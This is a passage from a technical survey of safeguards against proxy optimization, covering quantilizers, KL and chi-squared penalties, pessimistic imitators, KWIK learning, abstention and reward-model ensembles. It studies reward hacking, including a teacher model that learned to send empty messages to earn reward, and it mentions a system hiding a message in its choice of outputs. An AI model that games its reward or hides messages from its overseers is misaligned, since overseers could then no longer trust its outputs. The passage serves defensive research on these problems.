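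Another reply is that developers still need a way to train an agent to value good burritos, and they usually reward it according to somebody's verdicts. Such an agent may learn to value the verdicts instead, as the robotic hand apparently did. Turner's distinction describes what the training should produce, but it doesn't give developers a way to tell the two cooks apart while both are making good burritos.

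The objection is stronger when a system maximizes the conservative classifier's score than when the classifier only checks designs produced by another process. If that process isn't searching for the classifier's mistakes, a miss rate measured on ordinary atypical examples is relevant again. But if the system keeps revising rejected designs until one passes, the check becomes part of the search and the objection regains its force.

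## Limiting how far outputs may depart from the examples

When a classifier serves as the goal, one mistake in its boundary can determine everything the system makes. An alternative that needs no boundary is to limit how much more likely any particular output can be from the system than from the source of the examples. Suppose one burrito in a billion from ordinary kitchens contains a dangerous toxin. If no burrito may be more than 1,000 times as likely to come from the system as from an ordinary kitchen, the chance that the system makes a toxic one is at most one in a million per burrito, even if the designers don't know which burritos are toxic.

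### Bits of unnaturalness

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor's imaginary system builds burritos atom by atom and learns a *natural distribution* b over the burritos people make. Sampling from an accurate b would be about as safe as getting a burrito the usual way. If the machine can't build most burritos, it could instead sample from b restricted to a *feasible set* F of those it can build. Taylor warned that this can be dangerous, because if the only feasible burritos contain harmful nanomachines, the system is certain to make one, however improbable such burritos are under b.

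She therefore measured how far the system's output distribution f rises above b at any point, in *bits of unnaturalness*:

k = max over x of log2(f(x)/b(x))

Restricting the natural distribution b to the feasible set F divides the probability of every burrito in F by b(F), the natural probability of the whole set, so k = −log2 b(F). If F covers half of all natural burritos, k is 1 bit, and if it covers 1 in 1,000, k is about 10 bits.

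Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Since f(x) ≤ 2^k b(x) for every x,

E_f[c] = Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2^k Σ b(x)c(x) = 2^k E_b[c].

If a natural burrito has an expected harm of 0.000001, a system that samples from the 1-in-1,000 feasible set has an expected harm of at most 0.001.

The inequality holds for every such cost, including harms that nobody has thought of. It also holds however f was chosen, so even an optimizer searching for the most harmful f within the limit can't exceed the factor of 2^k. Like the density ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommended, k doesn't depend on which units the trainers use.

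But the limit only caps harm at a multiple of the rate at which ordinary examples cause it. If one ordinary burrito in 10,000 causes serious food poisoning, a 10-bit limit allows the system to raise that rate about 1,000-fold and poison about one customer in ten.

A *quantilizer* applies the same limit to choosing actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented it as Taylor's safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility, which might make money on the stock market without regard for whether they crash it. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their estimated value, then picks one at random from the top share q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. With q at 1%, the factor is 100, or about 6.6 bits.

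Best-of-n sampling similarly makes any output at most n times as likely, because an output must be among the n samples to be chosen. Choosing from 1,000 answers therefore produces a divergence of at most 10 bits from the original distribution. The true score can still decline within that limit, as the work on reward models found. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes ways to hedge between exploiting the proxy and staying close to the original distribution.

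The guarantee limits added harm but not lost benefit. In Taylor's example, making one burrito might change the course of history, for better or worse, through the butterfly effect. Suppose each burrito is equally likely to cause a distant disaster worth 1,000 units or to prevent one, so that the effects cancel on average. One bit is enough to discard all the burritos that would prevent a disaster, which raises the expected loss from zero to 1,000. The inequality permits this because it limits only the expected harm, which has doubled from 500 to 1,000. Taylor suggested limiting how well the system's computations can exploit such effects, but she had not worked out a method.

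### New methods, repeated outputs and biased examples

Taylor acknowledged that a strict limit might paralyse the system, because almost any new way of making burritos produces burritos that the old ways rarely produced. Suppose a machine folds every tortilla with a seam that only one handmade burrito in a billion has. The seam is harmless, but it alone adds 30 bits to the measured departure. Designers could compare f and b only on selected features, such as ingredients and temperature, and ignore seams. The inequality would then limit only harm that depends on those features, so it would not limit poisoning if the designers left out toxins. Taylor saw no clear solution, since someone has to decide which departures are safe.

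Adding examples can also tighten the limit when the trainers meant to loosen it. If they add as many bean burritos as there were beef ones, each beef burrito becomes half as likely under b, and a system that makes only beef burritos needs one more bit. Taylor thought this increase would be small unless the trainers added many examples, and said they could raise the limit to compensate.

Repetition loosens the limit. For independent outputs, the ratios multiply and the bits add, so twenty outputs at 1 bit each allow a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The total harm still at most doubles if it is just the sum of the harm from each burrito, but the larger factor matters when the harm depends on the whole sequence. For example, a system could encode a message by choosing a heavy burrito for each 1 and a light one for each 0. Each choice uses only 1 bit, but 20 burritos spell out a message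 that ordinary burritos would spell about once in a million times. Taylor worried that many burritos could reveal most of f, and that f might contain a dangerous message.

To fix this, she suggested limiting the choice of process as well. Suppose the system picks one of 1,000 equally common kitchens and orders every burrito there. The choice takes about 10 bits to specify, and any sequence of orders is then at most 1,000 times as likely as it would be from a randomly chosen kitchen, whether it contains 20 burritos or 20,000. The designers need a natural distribution over processes to do this, and any process unlike the ones people use will again look unnatural.

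Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, described a problem that biased examples can cause. Suppose a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in food, and all the example burritos date from that period. By the time the system makes its own, the excess has faded. No ordinary burrito is radioactive enough to fit b, so the unnaturalness of the feasible set is infinite. The designers respond by giving the system more options. Some of the examples contained scraps of tin foil, so b allows a little metal, and the system can now fill burritos with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon-12. These burritos have the expected radioactivity, so adding them to the feasible set lowers its measured unnaturalness.

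Taylor asked whether burritos containing nanomachines would be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed that they would, but said that b made them only improbable, while it ruled out normal burritos altogether. He added that he might have chosen a better example.

Both have a point. Suppose b gives the nanomachine burritos a total probability of 10^−12 and today's ordinary burritos 10^−15. Restricting the output to the first group makes it depart from b by about 40 bits, and restricting it to the second by about 50. A 10-bit limit rules out both groups, so the system makes nothing, while a 45-bit limit permits only the nanomachine burritos. The measure ranks the two groups wrongly, but this does harm only if the designers respond to a refusal by relaxing the limit or adding options until one passes.

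### Penalizing the average departure

Developers already use a looser version of this limit for language models. When they train a model to earn a reward R, they often subtract a penalty for departing from a base model b:

maximize E_f[R] − β × KL(f‖b), where KL(f‖b) = Σ f(x) log(f(x)/b(x))

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio over the system's outputs, while Taylor's k is the maximum. Suppose a system makes the one-in-a-billion toxic burrito 1% of the time and otherwise behaves naturally. The toxic burrito has become ten million times as likely, so k is about 23 bits. The KL divergence is about 0.2 bits, because only one output in a hundred has this ratio.

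The penalty therefore puts no fixed cap on any single output. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this objective makes f(x) proportional to b(x) exp(R(x)/β). The exponential factor has no upper limit if the reward has none. When β is 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an output's probability relative to another's by about 22,000, and a three-point advantage multiplies it by about 10^13.

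*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can make the penalty useless. Suppose the reward is the true value plus an error, and the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In the table, the natural chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for t above 1, and the system produces errors above t with probability 10/t.

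| Errors made more likely | Natural chance | Chance under the system | Gain in average reward | KL, bits | k, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | About 15 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | About 15 | 0.2 | 23 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | About 15 | 0.0004 | 43 |

The gain in reward is entirely error, and it stays the same as the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The maximum grows as the divergence shrinks, so a 10-bit limit on k would rule out all three rows. With suitable choices of t and the probabilities, a system can get any reward at any KL divergence above zero, with no gain in true value.

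If the error is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring random text and, for one of them, text from a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for high-scoring text. Producing the top-scoring result in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

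That is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. But the independence assumption seems false in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall anyway. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the current success of training on human feedback.

### Chi-squared penalties

The *chi-squared divergence* lies between the average and the maximum. It averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

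χ²(f‖b) = E_f[f(x)/b(x)] − 1

The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the system that makes toxic burritos 1% of the time, so a penalty on it would be hard to ignore. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) also argues that KL is too weak. The paper changes one line of a common method for training on preferences to add a chi-squared term, and proves that the result resists overoptimization.

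Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect the penalty to the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over what the base policy does. If the system does only things that the base policy sometimes does, then, measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.21, the true gain is at least 0.43. Designers can check whether this lower bound is positive without seeing the true reward, but they need to know r.

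A rare disaster can make r much smaller than it looks. Suppose burrito quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and one burrito in a million is poisoned, which lowers the true reward by a million units. The true reward then has a standard deviation of about 1,000, so a proxy that measures quality perfectly but ignores poison has a correlation of 0.001 with it. Trainers who tasted 200 burritos would almost certainly find no poison and would estimate r at nearly 1.

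Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare policies by their *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy under the usual penalty, but over time the patient's glucose left the healthy range. The occupancy measure reflects this accumulated effect. The table gives the true rewards (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

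| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

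Every penalty prevented the collapse. Switching from actions to occupancy mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared, especially for glucose. For the language model, which gives a single answer, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, and the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL training runs. The figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who can't see the true reward couldn't choose this way.

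Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(χ² − proxy gain²))

In the example above, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.43 to 0.53. Their method optimizes worst-case reward, and on that measure it beat the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in all their environments. It still depends on the assumed value of r, so it doesn't solve the problem of the rare poison.

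### When the base model is only an imitation

All these limits compare the system with b, but b is usually only a model of what trusted people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to the model while departing far from the people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the model takes it 1% of the time because the data don't rule it out. A system that copies the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the people.

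They prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the people and gives shorter programs more weight:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the people's behaviour so far. A second program copies it until some event that has never happened before, then switches to earning nearly the maximum reward.
2. If the reward and the event are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, say by 20 bits, so it starts with at least 2^−20 of the first one's weight.
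3. The event hasn't happened yet, so no amount of training data can separate the two programs.
4. When the event occurs, the system can adopt the switched behaviour for a one-off cost of about 20 bits.

Taylor's maximum doesn't help here. The imitator already gives the switched behaviour a probability of about 2^−20, so following it is a departure of about 20 bits by her measure too. Her post proposed learning b by a variant of the same idealized method. The inequality is still true, but an imitator that can't rule out disasters already has a high expected harm.

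Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. The trained system played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because the base model also predicted empty messages once the conversation contained them. Empty messages were at least as frequent in longer conversations, although the average KL penalty per token was lower. Another language model judged the base model's conversations better about 85% of the time against the 10-nat systems and 89% against the 20-nat ones.

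Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the base model probably overestimated how often people do this. They note that the systems were too weak to confirm the theorem, and that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action 10%, 3% and 0%, the action gets 0%, and a system with any finite KL limit can't take it. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Like the closure, it permits only what every remaining hypothesis permits. If the set contains a correct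 model of the people, a system that stays within a given limit relative to the imitator also stays within that limit relative to the people, whether the limit is on KL or on Taylor's maximum. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic system, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

### Results from current training

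Recent experiments with the KL penalty have had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on a judge model's verdicts, both without the penalty and with it at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the resulting models exploited the training judge in similar ways.

A stronger penalty can also reduce performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a weak base policy caps performance, while loosening the penalty lets the system exploit the reward again. This is a modern form of Taylor's paralysis problem. In one small-scale experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%. It kept the model's mix of correct and incorrect accepted answers the same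 as the base model's, when training without it would have improved that mix.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. It proposes penalizing the size of the training gradient instead, because exploits often lie on sharp peaks where a small change in the answer greatly changes the reward. This beat the KL penalty in several experiments with language models. The paper doesn't show that the method keeps a system out of regions where the reward is flat but wrong. If a reward model ignores a toxin, for example, the reward stays the same however much of the toxin is present.

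Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no such penalty, computed from the system and an automatic checker, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, A and B, and only one is correct. The training record is the same whichever it is, so a rule that uses only this record and makes B rarer when B is wrong will also make B rarer when B is right. The result is consistent with Taylor's inequality, which limits how much likelier an error can become but doesn't make errors rarer than under b.

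To reduce errors selectively, the trainers need information from outside the record. Moya and colleagues had only some of the accepted answers audited for correctness and used the results to adjust training. In their experiments, which included a language model, accepted errors fell and correct answers rose.

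## Finding ambiguities in the examples and asking about them

In a well-known machine learning story, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It worked so well after so little training that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, so the network only had to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues used this version of the story to introduce *inductive ambiguity*, in which the training data support two or more different verdicts on a case. They wanted a learner that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask how to classify one.

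The story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of it, found no original report behind any of them. In some versions the network looks for tanks hidden among trees, and in others it separates real tanks from plywood ones. The versions also differ on whether the giveaway was the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when retelling it in a book the same year. *Detecting Tanks* ruled out a widely used set of tank images as the source because the story was already in print by 1992.

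The essay traces the story to a question at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk he had heard about 50 years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. The essay infers that people who repeated the story turned his suggestion into a finding. It also identifies an army project from the early 1960s that may have been the subject of the talk. The researchers on that project were already planning to remove differences in overall brightness.

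Similar mistakes do occur. Taylor and colleagues report that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a classifier in his laboratory that identified insects on microscope slides very accurately. His group had prepared the slides for each kind of insect on a different day, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides to identify the insects. The essay argues that such errors rarely make a classifier useless. In a 2011 study it cites, a car detector still had 36% accuracy on a different collection of photographs, down from 57%.

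### Noticing a second idea

A learner that asks about its most doubtful cases may still miss the ambiguity. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has settled on brightness and asks questions to find exactly how bright a positive picture must be. It shows the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, unaware of what is being tested, labels them all "not tanks", and the classifier concludes that only very bright pictures count. Its questions refined the wrong concept instead of testing whether the user could have meant something else.

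The page suggests several ways to look for another concept that fits the examples. A learner could generate random instances of the concept it has learned and check whether it can tell them from the real positive examples. If it has learned to recognize bright pictures instead of tanks, for example, random bright pictures will look nothing like the photographs of tanks, so the positive examples must have something else in common. Or the designers could block the concept already learned, train again, and see whether a substantially different concept also fits.

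A commenter on the page thought that a moderately sophisticated system could already work out what was going on, for instance by predicting what a person would say about two proposed classifications. The commenter saw the difficulty as making the system care about the answer. Another replied that a system may be using the same kind of learning to find out what a "user" is and what users want, so designers can't assume it has already learned this.

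### Answering only when every rule agrees

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept include only the unambiguously positive instances, which requires a precise test for ambiguity. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) provides one in its definition of KWIK learning. An adversary picks the true rule from a known class and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and there must be a limit on how often the learner can say "I don't know".

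When the class of rules is finite and the labels are correct, the learner can keep every rule that fits the labels so far, answer if they all agree, and otherwise ask. Suppose it has seen Soviet tanks in sunshine, labelled positive, and American tanks under cloud, labelled negative, and is considering four rules.

| Rule | Soviet, sunny | American, cloudy | American, sunny | Soviet, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
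| Soviet tank | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sunny day | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Soviet tank on a sunny day | Yes | No | No | No |
| Soviet tank or sunny day | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The rules agree on both kinds of training example. They split on an American tank in sunshine, which two rules accept and two reject, so the learner asks about it. If the answer is no, "Soviet tank" and "Soviet tank on a sunny day" remain. These two disagree on a Soviet tank under cloud, so the learner asks about that as well. The second answer leaves only one rule, and the learner never needs to ask again.

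With n rules, the learner asks at most n − 1 questions. It asks only when the remaining rules disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one of them, and a correct answer never eliminates the true rule. Some sets of four rules need all three questions. Suppose one rule is "Soviet tanks" and the other three each add a single exception, for snow, fog or night. If the true rule has no exceptions, each answer removes only one rule.

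Before the learner asks anything, Soviet tanks in sunshine are the only inputs that all four rules in the table accept. This set is the closure from learning theory, and a conservative system could safely use it as its goal straight away. Once a person has confirmed that a Soviet tank under cloud counts and an American tank in sunshine doesn't, the goal expands to cover all Soviet tanks. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so it also holds when an optimizer chooses them.

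The method can also work with infinitely many possible rules. Suppose the calories in a burrito are a weighted sum of its scoops of beans, rice and cheese, with unknown weights. If one scoop of each gives 300 calories and a scoop of beans gives 100, then a scoop of rice and a scoop of cheese together give 200. The calories in cheese alone are still unknown, so the learner would ask about a burrito containing only cheese. With d ingredients and exact measurements, the learner needs at most d questions, because it asks only about burritos whose calories it can't work out from earlier answers.

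### Where the guarantee stops

Some simple classes require far too many questions. One is the class of rules such as "fresh and clean and warm", which require particular values for some of n yes-or-no features. A learner that is allowed mistakes can answer "no" whenever it is unsure, and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues show that a learner that must never be wrong may need a number of questions that grows as 2^(n/2). For 40 features, that is on the order of a million questions, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

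This comparison favours conservative concepts. All 41 mistakes are false negatives, which MIRI's researchers were willing to accept. A KWIK learner asks many questions because it must also be certain before it answers "no", and each negative answer may rule out very little. A system that only needs to be sure of its positive verdicts can reject doubtful cases without asking.

Noise increases the number of questions the learner must ask. Suppose people disagree about one kind of burrito, and the learner must estimate the share who would call it good to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The learner then needs 185 answers about that one kind, according to Li and colleagues' formula, (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ), with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

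KWIK learning also assumes realizability. If the intended concept was "tank with its engine running", all four rules in the table could agree on a verdict and be wrong. The learner will discover this if it eliminates every rule, but it may have given wrong answers before then. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes this assumption, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels needed can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. Even with realizability, efficient methods existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions, and not for neural networks.

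Taylor and colleagues also considered *conformal prediction*, which gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of one. The set contains the right label at about the rate the designer chooses, such as 95%, so an ambiguous picture will usually get both labels. But the guarantee requires that the examples were equally likely to arrive in any order, and an optimizer's choices break that condition. A 5% error rate is also too high if a single error could be disastrous.

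### Abstaining when an adversary chooses the inputs

Allowing a small rate of error makes more classes learnable. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that trains on labelled examples from one source and then classifies a batch of inputs from any source, including inputs an adversary designed after seeing the classifier. The learner may abstain on some inputs, and it sees the whole unlabelled batch before choosing which.

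Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier h and then looks for a second rule in the same class that agrees with h on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. In the tank example, h might be the rule "sunny day". If the batch contains 200 American tanks in sunshine, the rule "Soviet tank" fits the training data and disagrees with h on all 200, so the algorithm abstains on them.

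Let P be the source of the training data and Q the source of the batch. With high probability,

share of P on which it abstains + share of Q that it misclassifies ≤ ε.

For a class of VC dimension d and n examples in each set, ε is roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is about 1%. Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, achieves roughly d/n, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower √(d/n) rate is unavoidable when P and Q differ.

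There is no fixed limit on how often the algorithm abstains on Q, and there shouldn't be, since it may be right to answer nothing in a batch made up entirely of strange inputs. But the abstention rate on Q can exceed the rate on P only by as much as the two sources differ. If the algorithm abstains on 1% of P, and no set of inputs is more than 30 percentage points more common in Q than in P, it abstains on at most 31% of Q.

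The learner needs to see the batch because an adversary that finds one input the learner gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, and the copies stand out as a suspicious cluster only when the learner sees them together. Suppose good burritos have a salt content within some unknown range, and all the training examples are bad burritos. The good range could lie in any gap between them. If the learner abstains in gaps that contain more than k test inputs and calls every other input bad, it will make at most k mistakes.

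This guarantee is weaker than KWIK learning's. A 1% error rate allows 100 mistakes in a batch of 10,000, and any of them might be the burrito that an optimizer chooses to make. The main result also assumes realizability. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of each source, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below √η, so when η is 1%, the combined rate can be around 10%.

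In a small test, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters. They then added capital letters to the test data, or many copies of the letters that the classifier got wrong. A related algorithm that doesn't use the training labels kept accuracy high and abstained mostly on the capitals and the repeated errors. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) also describes the unlabelled test inputs as provably necessary in this setting.

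### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A system that proposes burritos one by one has no batch to inspect. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where inputs also arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert any number of its own among the ordinary ones. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted, though the labels are always correct. A wrong answer always counts as an error, while abstaining counts as an error only on ordinary inputs.

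If the learner knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs, it can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, measure the remaining uncertainty with a score that starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, where the designer chooses β, and never falls below 1. For each input, the learner calculates the score that would remain after each possible label. If both would remain large, it abstains, and otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger score. A mistake then cuts the score to at most three quarters of its value, so the number of mistakes can't exceed

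d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

Over T rounds, the learner abstains on at most 2T/β ordinary inputs in expectation. For rectangles in the plane, which have a VC dimension of 4, if T and β are both one million, the learner makes at most 192 mistakes and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average. These bounds hold however many inputs the adversary inserts, even if it reacts to the learner's earlier answers.

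A learner that doesn't know the ordinary distribution may have to make many more mistakes or abstain much more often. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the learner makes about T^α mistakes over T rounds, it must in some cases expect about d × T^(1 − α) abstentions on ordinary inputs. In a million rounds with d = 1, that could mean about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions. Their algorithm achieves this tradeoff when the adversary has fixed its inputs in advance. For an adversary that reacts to the learner, as an optimizer would, they have comparable results only for classes with additional structure, such as linear rules.

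These learners deliberately risk a mistake when they would learn a lot from it. That makes sense for a processor predicting which way a program will branch, one of the paper's motivating examples, because a wrong prediction loses a little time, but it makes less sense when the mistake could be eating a poisoned burrito.

### Training networks to disagree

A neural network can represent far too many rules for a learner to list those that fit. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train a few classifiers that agree on the labelled data and differ elsewhere. (Finn's was the robot that held a block in front of its camera.) Their method, DivDis, gives one network several output layers, or heads, and minimizes

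Σᵢ loss(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ<ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(mᵢ‖m).

The first term makes each head fᵢ fit the labelled examples. In the second term, I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The third term compares a head's average prediction mᵢ with the expected share of each class m, which stops a head from differing from the others just by giving every new input the same label. A person then labels a few inputs on which the heads disagree, and the designers keep the head that does best.

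Suppose the unlabelled photographs show Soviet and American tanks in sunshine and under cloud, with equal numbers of each combination. The outputs of a head that has learned "Soviet" and one that has learned "sunny" then have zero mutual information, while the outputs of two identical heads have one bit. Asking about one photograph of an American tank in sunshine is enough to choose between "Soviet" and "sunny".

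The method can't reveal the ambiguity if all the Soviet tanks in the unlabelled photographs are in sunshine too, and all the American ones under cloud. If tank type and weather go together in 90% of those photographs, a head that classifies by tank type and one that classifies by weather still share about 0.53 bits of information, which the objective penalizes. Two other heads that disagree more often but make less sense may then score better.

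Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have worked on the same problem under the name *concept extrapolation*. One of their tests used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the far right of the level during training, so an agent may learn to go right instead of getting the coin. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), they reported that an agent using their algorithm, ACE, pursued the coin after it had moved, without any new reward information. A later version, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), encourages the classifiers to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabelled inputs, which suits cases where the misleading correlation still holds in the rest. It matched or beat earlier methods on image tests in which a misleading feature predicted every training label. It was also competitive on the measurement-tampering benchmarks of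 Roger and colleagues without training on the unreliable cases.

Such tests usually involve two features the researchers chose in advance, such as a bird and its background. Examples of real burritos may share thousands of properties, and two heads can represent only one disagreement at a time.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement reveals an ambiguity only if at least one of the models has learned the right concept. Suppose each of five classifiers wrongly accepts 10% of bad burritos. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 in 100,000 bad burritos will get past all five. But if half of each classifier's mistakes come from the same gap in their shared data, at least 5% will.

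Research on reward models has found both effects. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model supplied the true score in place of people. They trained several smaller reward models from different random starting points and optimized either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n selection, this almost eliminated the fall in the true score. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to achieve this.

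Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that models pretrained separately made a better ensemble than models that differed only in the random seed for their final training. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. On some kinds of answer all the models made similar errors, so there was no disagreement to penalize and optimization favoured those answers.

A newer method, from *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), adjusts a reward model to give low scores to the answers the system currently favours, while still fitting the human comparisons. In tests on summarizing text, the researchers could then optimize without a KL penalty and still get good summaries. The method searches for the reading of the comparisons that scores those answers lowest, which a few random models might miss. But it can only find readings that the network can represent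 and that fit the comparisons. If people always preferred answers containing some error they hadn't noticed, the pessimistic model would have to prefer those answers too.

### A cautious Bayesian bound

MIRI's 2016 talk proposed Bayesian learning as a way to loosen the realizability assumption. Let P be the unknown correct distribution over rules and Q the one the system uses. The *grain of truth* assumption is that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. Expected harm under P is then at most k times expected harm under Q, by the same inequality used for Taylor's bits of unnaturalness. If k is 1,000, a system that keeps its estimated risk below one in a billion keeps the real risk below one in a million. The talk described early results on avoiding catastrophes in some settings, but the work was unfinished.

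Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a check that blocks dangerous actions. A simple version of the argument has four steps:

1. Let w₀ be the probability that the system gives the true theory at the start, and wₜ its probability after t observations.
2. If the observations really follow the true theory, the expected value of 1/wₜ never rises. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then shows that 1/wₜ has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/(δw₀).
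3. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps a probability above δw₀.
4. If the system considers every theory whose probability is at least δw₀, the true chance of harm from an action is no greater than the highest chance that any of these theories gives it.

With w₀ = 1/1,000 and δ = 1%, the system has to consider every theory with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. Up to 100,000 theories can meet that threshold, and any one of them can block an action. The bound doesn't require independent observations, and it holds for an action that an optimizer chose. The method resembles the pessimistic imitator from the previous section, which also relies only on what every plausible model allows.

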